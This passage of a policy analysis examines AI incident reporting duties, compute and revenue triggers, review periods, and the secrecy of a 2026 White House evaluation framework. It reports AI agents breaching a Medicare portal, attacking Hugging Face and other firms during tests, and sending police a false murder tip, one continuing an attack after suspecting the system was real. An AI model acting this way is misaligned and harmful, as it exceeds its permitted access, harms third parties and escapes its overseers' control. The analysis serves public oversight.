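|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicare portal** | Covered if the breach was serious: 17 August | Probably not covered; otherwise 27 August | Probably not covered; otherwise 15 August |
| **Hugging Face** | Covered unless the exemption for testing applies: 25 July | Covered only if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that raised catastrophic risk: 4 August | Same condition: 23 July |
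| **Three organisations** | Probably covered, with the same doubt about testing: 29 July | Probably not covered; otherwise 8 August | Probably not covered; otherwise 27 July |
| **Three companies** | Covered if the breaches were serious, with the same doubt: around the start of August | Probably not covered; otherwise mid-August | Probably not covered; otherwise within three days of Google learning of it |
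| **Visa forms** | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The state laws don't cover most of these incidents because nobody was injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars. Their remaining clause covers models that deceive their developers, but Anthropic says its models mostly believed they were in a simulation, which makes deception hard to argue. Cross reports that the model that submitted the visa forms wasn't a frontier model, so the state laws may not have applied to it at all.

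The EU definition covers more, but an incident must still be "serious" to count. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, classed the breach of its portal as low impact. OpenAI could have given the same reason for filing nothing with the Commission.

The exemption for models still in testing may also apply to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But Arnold and Llerena report that some of those agents were built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had put on sale two days before the attack began, so the exemption seems a weaker defence for Sol than for the unreleased model that was also used. Even if the Code applied to Hugging Face and to Anthropic's three organisations, both deadlines fell before 2 August, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

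### What the delays suggest

The Medicare case is the most widely cited argument for a duty. OpenAI emailed the Australian government at least 29 days after recording the breach, and it sent the email to a public inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the way it notified the government "unacceptable", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". A deadline like the EU's would have weakened this explanation, because the first report doesn't have to identify the cause. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company has since said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

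But a deadline would have saved less time than the outcry suggests. The delay lasted 84 days, and OpenAI took up to 55 of them to discover the breach. New York's 72-hour rule would have brought the notice forward by 26 days, the EU's five-day rule by 24, and California's 15-day rule by 14. None of them would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, since the reports would have gone to authorities in those jurisdictions.

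Australian officials lost time too. They checked the inbox once a day and took almost 36 hours to see the email. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, heard on 15 September, and Albanese's office heard on 19 September. A rule that named a duty officer as the recipient might have saved most of these nine days. The government was also in no hurry to tell the public. On 18 September a Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed.

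Slow discovery also caused much of the delay in other cases. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its three incidents, then told the public within six days. On 18 July one of its agents sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The company discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic also found in August that its first search had missed an incident from January.

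These cases fit the example of the untested developer, since a company can't report what it hasn't looked for. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't help with this, but a requirement to monitor test runs and review the logs would reveal incidents sooner. Anthropic says real-time monitoring of its evaluation logs would have helped.

Google's case is better evidence of reluctance. Irregular says it notified the developers concerned in late July. By mid-September OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents from its tests, so informed observers had good reason to wonder about Google. Under the unravelling argument, the last silent company should then speak up. But Google didn't publicly confirm the breaches until the Wall Street Journal asked, about seven weeks after Irregular's warning. According to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May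 security test* (2026), Google said the breaches hadn't warranted public disclosure because nobody was harmed. It compared them to a "bug bounty", a scheme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Jack Cable, who runs a security start-up, objected that models were carrying out real cyberattacks.

Google had already notified the affected companies and, at some point, the federal authorities, so its public silence doesn't prove that it kept the government uninformed. A legal deadline would have produced a dated record that settled the question.

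Outsiders who asked for more information after the summer's incidents also had little power to compel its release. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress complained that OpenAI hadn't released the relevant logs. MeriTalk reports that on 30 July a coalition of policy and research groups asked the administration to open an independent investigation into the Hugging Face attack and to examine whether existing reporting mechanisms were adequate. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the attack showed a need for better information-sharing requirements.

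### Disclosures that nobody forced

Anthropic's three incidents are the best evidence for the opposite view. The company found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It would have had a good chance of keeping them quiet, because neither of the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed an intrusion, and the only other company known to have the facts was its contractor. Anthropic notified the organisations it could reach three days after finding the incidents. It then published an account that included unflattering details, such as that one of its models had continued an attack after recognising that it was probably in a real system.

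OpenAI also disclosed smaller matters. In late September it said it had notified "dozens" of organisations, including governments and universities, whose websites its models might have affected. *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* (Metz, Stone and Bleiberg) reports that most of the activity reviewed so far was routine research. Altman conceded that the company hadn't worked as fast as it would like, and said it was balancing transparency with the need to search huge activity logs and work with the affected organisations.

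The EU, California and New York rules probably didn't require Anthropic to report the visa forms or the false murder tip, because neither seems to fit their definitions, but Anthropic disclosed both. It said it had briefed the White House and notified every agency involved, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). Police had no particular reason to trace the tip to Anthropic, because their system had marked it as spam.

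Officials still didn't want to depend on the company's goodwill. A spokesman for the Federal Trade Commission said that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". But no general federal law required them to report incidents, and the framework the White House completed in August reportedly has no process for reporting them publicly.

The companies made these disclosures under some pressure, even where no rule covered the particular incident. OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack five days after the victim had announced a breach and begun investigating. Anthropic began its own review because of OpenAI's announcement. It published its findings three days before the Commission gained the power to fine it, although nothing suggests that this new power determined the timing. American officials had also shown in June that they could take a model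 off the market.

OpenAI has since promised, in its framework of 16 September, to publish incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", on which the company aims to publish a first notice "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The cases that matter most to outside governments therefore have the vaguest deadline. Publishing early could expose a security flaw that the victim hasn't fixed, but OpenAI could still tell the government concerned in private.

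The five cases don't show how many others companies kept secret. All five involved someone else's computers, so a developer that stayed silent risked the owner or an independent researcher finding out. Neither a dangerous result in a company's own hacking test nor a decision to let a model work unsupervised on its successor leaves evidence outside the company, so a developer could hide either for months with much less risk of exposure. Its willingness to report a break-in is therefore weak evidence that it would report these too.

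## Can fixed rules keep up with the models?

Writing a detailed rule takes work up front that saves effort each time someone applies it, so most of that work is wasted if the models change before officials have applied the rule many times. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses this trade-off for law in general. A rule, such as a speed limit, sets out what the law requires before people act. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves whoever judges the driver to decide much of that afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards usually take more work to apply, because the driver and the judge each have to work out what "reasonable" means.

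A duty to report a breach within five days is a rule in this sense. CAISI's testing agreements are closer to standards, because officials and developers settle most of the details when a model arrives.

### When a rule is worth writing

Let *F* be the extra cost of writing the rule. Let *a* be the cost of one review under the rule and *b* the cost of one under the standard, counting both the officials' time and the developer's. If officials carry out *n* reviews before the rule is outdated, the rule costs *F* + *na* and the standard costs *nb*. The rule is therefore cheaper when

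*n*(*b* − *a*) > *F*.

With invented values of *F* = 100, *a* = 2 and *b* = 12, each review under the rule saves 10. Officials therefore recover the cost of writing the rule after ten reviews, when both approaches have cost 120, and save with each further review.

How long ten reviews take depends on how often new models appear. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many standard tests into one capability score for each model. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that, by Epoch AI's count, the lead changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median leader kept the top score for about seven weeks. If officials review each new leader once, the tenth review comes after about 16 months, and the rule has to stay useful for longer than that.

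Officials also review models that never take the lead in capability. If CAISI carried out its 40 or so evaluations after the first agreements of August 2024, it averaged about two a month. At that rate, ten reviews would take only about five months.

A rule can also make mistakes by covering too much or too little compared with a standard, a possibility Kaplow considers. If such mistakes cost an extra 5 per review, the saving falls from 10 to 5, and the rule needs more than 20 reviews, or almost three years of new leaders, to become cheaper overall than the standard. If they cost 10 or more, it never does.

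The formula leaves out one of Kaplow's arguments for rules, that people are more likely to follow the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. A developer can read a five-day deadline without hiring a lawyer. But lawmakers can decide separately whether to fix each part of a law, because a trigger, a deadline and a list of tests can each go out of date at a different speed.

### Training compute as a trigger

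Training compute has practical advantages as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model. Belfield adds that a compute trigger keeps the burden low, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. But officials want to know about dangerous abilities, and compute is becoming a less reliable guide to them.

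GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training it learns from a huge body of text, and in post-training it learns to do particular things well. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason then made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch's rough estimate is that a developer using these methods could get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

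In Epoch's simplified example, a model that would have cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training could be matched by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. Such a reduction in pre-training could take a model from above a threshold to below it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that if GPT-5 had followed the trend of earlier GPT models, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 operations, ten times California's threshold.

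The table compares Epoch AI's compute estimates for five models with the European and Californian thresholds. Epoch labels the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative and the other three likely.

| Model and release date | Estimated training compute | Capability score | EU threshold, 10^25 | California threshold, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4**, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 | Above | Above |
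| **GPT-5**, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | Above | Below |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet**, February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.8 | Above | Below |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro**, April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 | Just below | Below |
| **Kimi K2.5**, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.4 | Below | Below |

Grok 4 took about 50 times as much compute as DeepSeek V4 Pro, yet their scores are too close to say which model is more capable. This is partly because DeepSeek's model came nine months later, when developers knew how to get more from each operation. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks, so some scores are too high. Even so, a trigger set at 10^26 operations would have caught only one of these five models, the one with the second-lowest score.

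DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated training compute is 3% below the EU threshold, but the estimate could easily be wrong by more than that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators rely on developers' own figures, and that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical means of checking them. It is also unclear what to count. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute that went into a large model used to write its training material.

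A developer may also avoid the threshold deliberately. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe four ways to build a model with frontier abilities while staying below the threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model it already has, or let the finished model use more computation on each task. *Beyond Training* finds that none of the regimes it compares attaches a duty to the computation a finished model uses.

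A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace it grows tenfold in 20 months, so in two years large developers would routinely exceed a threshold that only the largest model exceeds today. Epoch expected GPT-5 to be an exception to this trend and thought GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. If Epoch was right, compute may again help identify the most capable models, but the threshold would need raising more often.

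### Capability and revenue as triggers

A trigger based on capability is closer to what officials care about, but it works only after someone has tested the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that regulators more often base triggers on computing power, revenue or spending. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure.

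A spending threshold has the same weakness as a compute threshold. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a training cost threshold of $100 million. In Epoch's simplified example, the cheaper method cuts the total cost from $202 million to $22 million, so the bill would no longer cover the model even though it would be just as capable.

Revenue is easier to check, because accountants already report it, and it doesn't fall when training becomes more efficient. But it measures the company's size. A start-up with rich investors could train a frontier model before selling anything, while a company with huge sales might build only modest models. California and New York avoid the second problem by counting a company as a large developer only if it also passes a compute threshold, but capable models can still fall below that threshold.

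A law could instead use revenue, spending or past compute to decide which companies it covers, and then require each one to report on its most capable models, however it trained them. Developers would gain nothing by keeping one model just below the limit. The law would still miss a newcomer that had never passed any of the limits, so officials would need the power to add such a company.

### Review periods and the pace of releases

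The median leader stays on top for seven weeks. A 30-day wait for every new leader would take up about three-fifths of that time, and a 90-day wait would outlast it. Developers also worry about competitors who don't have to wait. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. That gap is within Khanna's range for the American lead over China.

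Long reviews would also overlap. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April. If government testers had received each model 90 days before release, they would have been working on all three in the last week of January. With 30 days each, only GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 would have overlapped, for about two days. A 90-day review also requires a developer to have a finished model three months before launch. Many developers would have to delay a release or hand over an early version whose test results might not apply to the final one.

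These calculations suggest that a strict 90-day review of every release would be impractical. They aren't evidence against a 90-day review of an occasional model with a major new ability, or against access that starts early and doesn't delay the launch.

A review period counted back from release also starts too late if the developer is already using the model itself. Suppose Alder's engineers start using a new model for research in June and plan to release it in October. A 30-day period would begin in September, after the model has done three months of work on its successor. A quarterly report would reach officials sooner, but if a company files on 30 June and starts using a model on 1 July, they may not hear about it until the end of September. Epoch AI finds that the highest capability score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or 3.5 points a quarter, which is more than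 GPT-5.5's 2.4-point gain over GPT-5.4.

Lawmakers could deal with this by changing the event that starts the period. If a company had to notify officials within a week of first using a more capable model for its own research, the deadline would work equally well whether developers released two models a year or ten.

### When every model passes the test

Benchmarks tend to stop being useful within one to three years, Epoch AI reports, because the best models score close to the maximum. A simple model shows why this makes them hard to compare. Suppose a test has 100 tasks of similar difficulty, and that a model's chance of solving each one is

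*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*c* − *d*)),

where *c* is the model's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the tasks. A model whose ability equals the difficulty solves half the tasks. If its successor is one unit better, it solves about 73, and officials can see the improvement easily. Now take a model that is already four units above the difficulty. It solves about 98 tasks, and a successor that is one unit better solves about 99. The improvement in ability is the same, but the scores differ by a single task, which could be luck.

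A written rule that requires this test would still produce a report for every model, but readers could learn almost nothing from the reports about which models are better. Developers could also train their models on similar tasks once they knew what the test contained.

An old test can still serve as a threshold for requiring stronger safeguards. If a model that breaks into all ten practice networks is dangerous enough to need them, that remains true after ten other models have done the same. Officials need new tests to find out how much more dangerous the newest model is.

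Independent testers can replace old tests quickly. In the July issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI said that in the previous month it had added nine benchmarks to those it tracks, and then another 13. It had also just launched MirrorCode, a test in which models can spend weeks rebuilding real programs from scratch. The best model scored 56%, so the test could still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. A legislature can't work at this speed, but it could require developers to include at least one relevant test on which their model doesn't already score near the maximum. The EU's Code of Practice similarly requires each company to define at least one risk tier that its models haven't reached.

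### Changing the numbers without a new law

Supporters of fixed rules reply that lawmakers can let officials update a rule. Article 51 of the EU AI Act directs the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary, and to add benchmarks and indicators, as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are regulations that take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

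The Commission doesn't seem to have used this power to change the number. *Beyond Training*, written in September 2026, still gives it as 10^25. California's process is slower by design, because only the legislature can change SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, beginning by 1 January 2027, whether to update them.

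In the invented example, suppose that revising the rule costs 20, while writing a new one costs 100. Each revision must then be used for more than two reviews to recover its cost. If officials review only new leaders, that takes a little over three months, roughly as long as the EU's minimum objection period. Delegated powers could keep a threshold reasonably current, but they are too slow for a list of hacking tests.

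Officials also have to know which way to move the number, since growing training runs are a reason to raise it and more efficient methods are a reason to lower it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute limits to pause dangerous development, with an expert panel regularly revising them. The panel would test what models trained with a given amount of compute can do. Such a panel would also be useful for a reporting law, though two models trained with the same compute could still have very different abilities.

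The deadline for reporting a break-in hardly needs revising, because it doesn't depend on what models can do. But the definition of a break-in may need to change, as the "control incidents" of 2026 showed.

### Who carries out the reviews

Flexible arrangements avoid some of the work of writing rules but need capable staff for every review. CAISI has few resources for this. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the year's funding at about $15 million, because CAISI also received a $10 million loan spread over two years.

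| Body | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| **CAISI** | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with the loan (FedScoop, Transformer) | Less than a third of UK AISI's (Transformer) |
| **UK AISI** | Almost six times CAISI's funding, so nearly $90 million (Transformer) | More than three times CAISI's (Transformer) |
| **EU AI Office** | Part of the Commission's digital department, so hard to separate | More than 125 in 2025, by the Commission's count |

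Only some of the AI Office's staff supervise frontier developers, because the office also promotes AI in Europe and works on other parts of the AI Act. Its written rules require skilled people too, because someone has to read the Model Reports and notice what a company has left out.

If CAISI carries out 24 evaluations a year, its $15 million budget allows at most $625,000 for each one. The actual amount is lower, because the budget also pays for research, dealing with companies and coordinating other agencies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that it was hard to recruit testers who could earn far more in the private sector. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored a bill to give CAISI $20 million a year, said it would eventually need closer to $100 million.

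Officials have also disrupted CAISI's leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and by November the centre still had only an acting head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The centre's experience is valuable in a flexible system because much of what people know about how to test a model and what to ask its developer is not written down.

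Transformer found that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. The companies chose what to list, so CAISI may have discovered some that were left out, but the gap is what one would expect from the difference in staff.

Flexible testing also requires agreement to keep some tests the same for a while. If CAISI used new methods for every model, it might learn a great deal about each one but couldn't tell whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's. The tests it keeps will go out of date just as they would under a rule.

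### What compliance costs

There are few measurements of what it costs to comply with the new reporting laws. When the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in 2024, it estimated that they would take all the companies together about 5,000 hours a year, roughly two and a half full-time jobs. It never finalized the rule, so nobody could compare the estimate with the actual hours.

The paperwork would cost little compared with training a model. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. A team of 20 people, at a hypothetical $400,000 each per year, would cost $8 million a year, less than 2% of that. Running extra tests and protecting sensitive reports would add to the cost, although a careful developer would do some of this even if no law required it.

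Belfield's estimate of one or two frontier runs a year may also understate the burden. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in less than five months. If a law treats each as a new model, OpenAI has to file four reports, even if the models share much of their training.

Waiting to launch could cost a developer far more than filing reports. A developer that expects a new model to bring in an extra $10 million a day (also an invented figure) would lose $300 million in sales during a compulsory 30-day delay, nearly 40 times the yearly cost of the compliance team. A duty to report before launch avoids almost all of this loss if the developer can release the model while officials are still reading the report.

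## How official discretion and company disclosures are held to account

The officials who receive a developer's reports often have power over its business. They could clear one company's customers quickly and leave a rival's waiting, punish a firm that has criticised the government, or ignore problems at a firm they like. Companies can also abuse the arrangement by sending officials reports that nobody outside the company can check. The August 2026 framework lacked most of the usual safeguards against such abuse, and the White House's refusal to publish it led to a lawsuit.

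### Who has read the August framework

The White House briefed companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds Google, but her source said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't seen the details before that day, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. This is hard to reconcile with Axios' report that three of them had commented on a draft, unless officials showed them only part of it or later changed it.

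Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* notes that the June executive order doesn't require officials to publish the framework. The White House declined to comment to Axios and didn't answer when Semafor asked for its reasons (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*). ABC Color's *La Casa Blanca planea mantener en secreto su marco sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) suggested that the secrecy was partly due to the order's classified tests of cyber capability, but this was the newspaper's own inference.

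Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked for the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) gave the agencies 20 working days. When they didn't produce the records, the group sued four of them on 1 September. The group's *Complaint* (2026) quotes an unnamed White House official who told Axios that things being unclassified didn't mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone".

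The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the reply. One record is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cites another, a 24 May draft of the AI security order that Trump signed nine days later, as its record of the framework's legal authority. The other 28 are messages sent to AI developers between 25 June and 17 September that identify the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

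The government says it is withholding the framework mainly because disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. It relies on a FOIA exemption for classified information, although the official quoted in August had implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later. The rules have long allowed this even after a request arrives, provided a senior official oversees the decision. The government also cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects cyber threat information that companies give to officials. The Act seems unlikely to cover a procedure that officials wrote themselves.

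Its remaining grounds for withholding the text are the legal privileges for internal deliberations and presidential communications. Courts have long held that the first privilege no longer protects a document once officials adopt it as policy. The privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents, but in 2013 a federal judge rejected it for an unclassified directive on foreign aid that President Obama had signed and officials had circulated widely. She warned against governing by "secret law". Protect Democracy can make a similar argument because officials have shown the framework to private companies, but that won't help if the court accepts that the text is classified. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on any of these grounds in the documents it reviewed.

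### The coalition and the smaller developers

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework. They included conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, and consumer groups such as Public Citizen (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the signatories accept that officials may need to withhold some parts, but they want the standards, requirements, structure and operational details released. They argue that Congress also needs these while it works on AI legislation.

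The signatories don't agree on how much control the government should have. R Street's Adam Thierer fears a "de facto licensing regime", while Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for enforceable federal rules. Neither can tell from the published order whether the administration has created such a regime or such rules.

Gold reports that smaller and open-model companies were generally left out of the administration's talks. A developer that has read the framework knows whom to call and when to deliver a model, and can plan its launch around that. Semafor reports concern in the industry that companies without this information may not opt in to a review. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) describes the coalition's argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers while everyone else works without this information.

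Nolan reports that some people expect the reported exclusion of open models to help their developers catch up with the leading companies, because they will face fewer regulatory obstacles. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. A hospital might choose a closed model that officials have reviewed over an equally safe open model that they won't review. Trusted partners have an advantage too, since a bank that receives a new model weeks before its competitors can fix its software first.

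*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026) and *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (Chavez, 2026) supported Protect Democracy's request for a quick ruling. Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, the start-up that had already sued over the Fable 5 directive, and Chavez invests in start-ups. The complaints about lost business are mostly predictions so far. A small developer can't find out which companies have had early access, so it would have trouble proving that it had lost a customer because of the framework.

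### What the government has good reason to keep secret

The government has good security reasons to keep the thresholds and tests secret. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, developers could train their models on them, and a company could avoid review by making its model fail just enough of them. Foreign intelligence services might also learn which weaknesses in American networks worry officials most. Protect Democracy hasn't asked for the thresholds or the classified benchmarks.

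The case for hiding the procedure is much weaker. An attacker gains little from knowing which office a developer should contact, how many days officials have to reply, or who can overrule them. Officials could publish the procedure with sensitive details blacked out, such as where the government stores a model's weights. They may also want secrecy so they can revise the framework without a public argument over each change, but that has little to do with security.

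Publishing the names of the trusted partners is harder to justify. Someone who knew which banks had received a model that finds software flaws would also know which banks hadn't, and might attack those first. The government also says that it compiled the names from customer lists that developers had submitted in confidence. But officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners, and perhaps the number in each industry, without naming any. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether officials chose the partners for their role in defending important systems or for their connections to the administration.

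### Publishing the procedure and protecting the findings

Officials can publish how a review works while keeping what they learn from it confidential. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, has public regulations that limit a first review to 45 days and an investigation to another 45, but the law bars it from publishing what companies file. The EU does much the same with its public Code of Practice and confidential Model Reports.

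Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares this with banking, where outside auditors know how the rules define a violation. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had advised the administration to choose which developers to review instead of judging each model separately. If the administration published its list of developers, a small company would at least know whether officials expected to hear from it.

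Published procedures would also help independent evaluators. Protect Democracy argues that these evaluators can't know whether the federal review covers the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, so they may repeat official work or recommend safeguards that conflict with it. Publishing the exact test would spoil it, but officials could say which kinds of behaviour they examine.

### Trade secrets and public-records requests

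Developers will share less if competitors can read their reports. US law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) exempts confidential commercial information from mandatory disclosure. To qualify for the exemption, companies once had to show that disclosure would probably cause them substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information now qualifies as confidential if the company normally keeps it private, at least if the government has promised to do the same.

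This protects nearly everything a developer is likely to tell CAISI, including embarrassing facts that no competitor could use. California goes further and exempts SB 53 reports from its public-records law altogether. EU law lets officials withhold a document to protect a company's commercial interests unless an overriding public interest requires its release, so a journalist can at least argue that people need to know about a danger.

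Even a successful public-records request may take too long. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the federal backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, when a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average. At the recent pace, the leading AI model would change about three times in that time. Public-records law is better suited to finding out years later whether officials behaved fairly than to correcting a decision before a model launches.

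### Reports to legislators

Legislators can receive details that officials won't give to the public. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reports to Congress every year and publishes an unclassified version of the report. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will send the state legislature an anonymised summary of incidents. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to report by August 2029 to the European Parliament and the member states on how the law is working.

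According to Protect Democracy, Congress hadn't seen the August framework by the time of the lawsuit. Legislators had a similar problem with GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July to coordinate fixes for software flaws. It depends on a law that protects companies from liability when they share cyber threat information, and that law was due to expire on 30 September. Congress therefore had to consider extending the protection without public information on which companies were taking part or on what terms.

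A useful yearly report would give the number of models submitted, how long each review took, which restrictions officials requested and how many partners they refused. There are so few developers that this information might identify a company, so Congress would probably need a classified version. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could then compare individual cases to see whether officials had treated similar companies alike.

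### Written reasons and appeals

Officials who have to explain their decisions in writing will find it harder to favour a company for reasons they can't defend. According to Protect Democracy, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the June directive, which gave no technical explanation. Export regulations let companies appeal against many decisions, but appeals normally go to the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security. In this case that was Jeffrey Kessler, who would have had to overrule his superior, the commerce secretary, to grant an appeal. Congress has also exempted most export decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies.

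Courts have still required some fairness in national security cases. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms it had bought near a US Navy site in Oregon. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls should have been able to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before losing its property. A developer might claim the same right if officials took a model off the market, though it isn't clear that a court would treat the two situations alike.

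OpenAI would have had even less to appeal against when it limited customer access to GPT-5.6 Sol, because it said it was following a request. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission must give a provider its preliminary findings and a chance to reply before fining it. EU judges can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider can also ask the Commission to reconsider its decision to designate a model as one with systemic risk, but it must give new reasons and wait at least six months, by which time the model may be out of date.

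### Whistleblowers

An employee who knows a report is false can alert officials even when no outsider could have found the error. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack and that the company ignored them. OpenAI's executives called for faster testing, and the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. If those employees had gone to a regulator, officials could have asked about the tests before any agent attacked an outside company.

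SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and normally share reports with directors every quarter. The chapter doesn't cover contractors or an engineer in another department who happens to find evidence of a risk, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law. An employee worried about careless test security might also struggle to show that the carelessness created a catastrophic risk.

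EU whistleblower law protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act. If a company punishes someone after a report, it has to prove that it had another reason. People may also go to the press if officials fail to act within a set period, usually three months. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws to federal officials.

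The law protects federal employees who report a colleague for favouring a company. But if the evidence is classified, they can take it only to approved recipients, such as an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees.

### Auditors and who pays them

An external auditor can compare a company's reports with its internal records. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may go easy on it to keep the contract. This problem was serious enough in financial auditing that Congress reformed the industry in 2002, after Enron collapsed. The reform made independent board committees responsible for hiring auditors, stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created a body to inspect auditors.

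California took some steps in this direction with two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors, which companies could use to check who they were hiring. The bill's 2025 text also gave people a way to report an auditor's misconduct to the state, so officials could notice when several clients complained about the same auditor.

SB 813 creates the framework for independent assessments. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. Companies would have had a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The attorney general's power to withdraw approval was meant to limit this. Legislators had more than a year to amend both bills, so the enacted terms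 may differ from these early texts.

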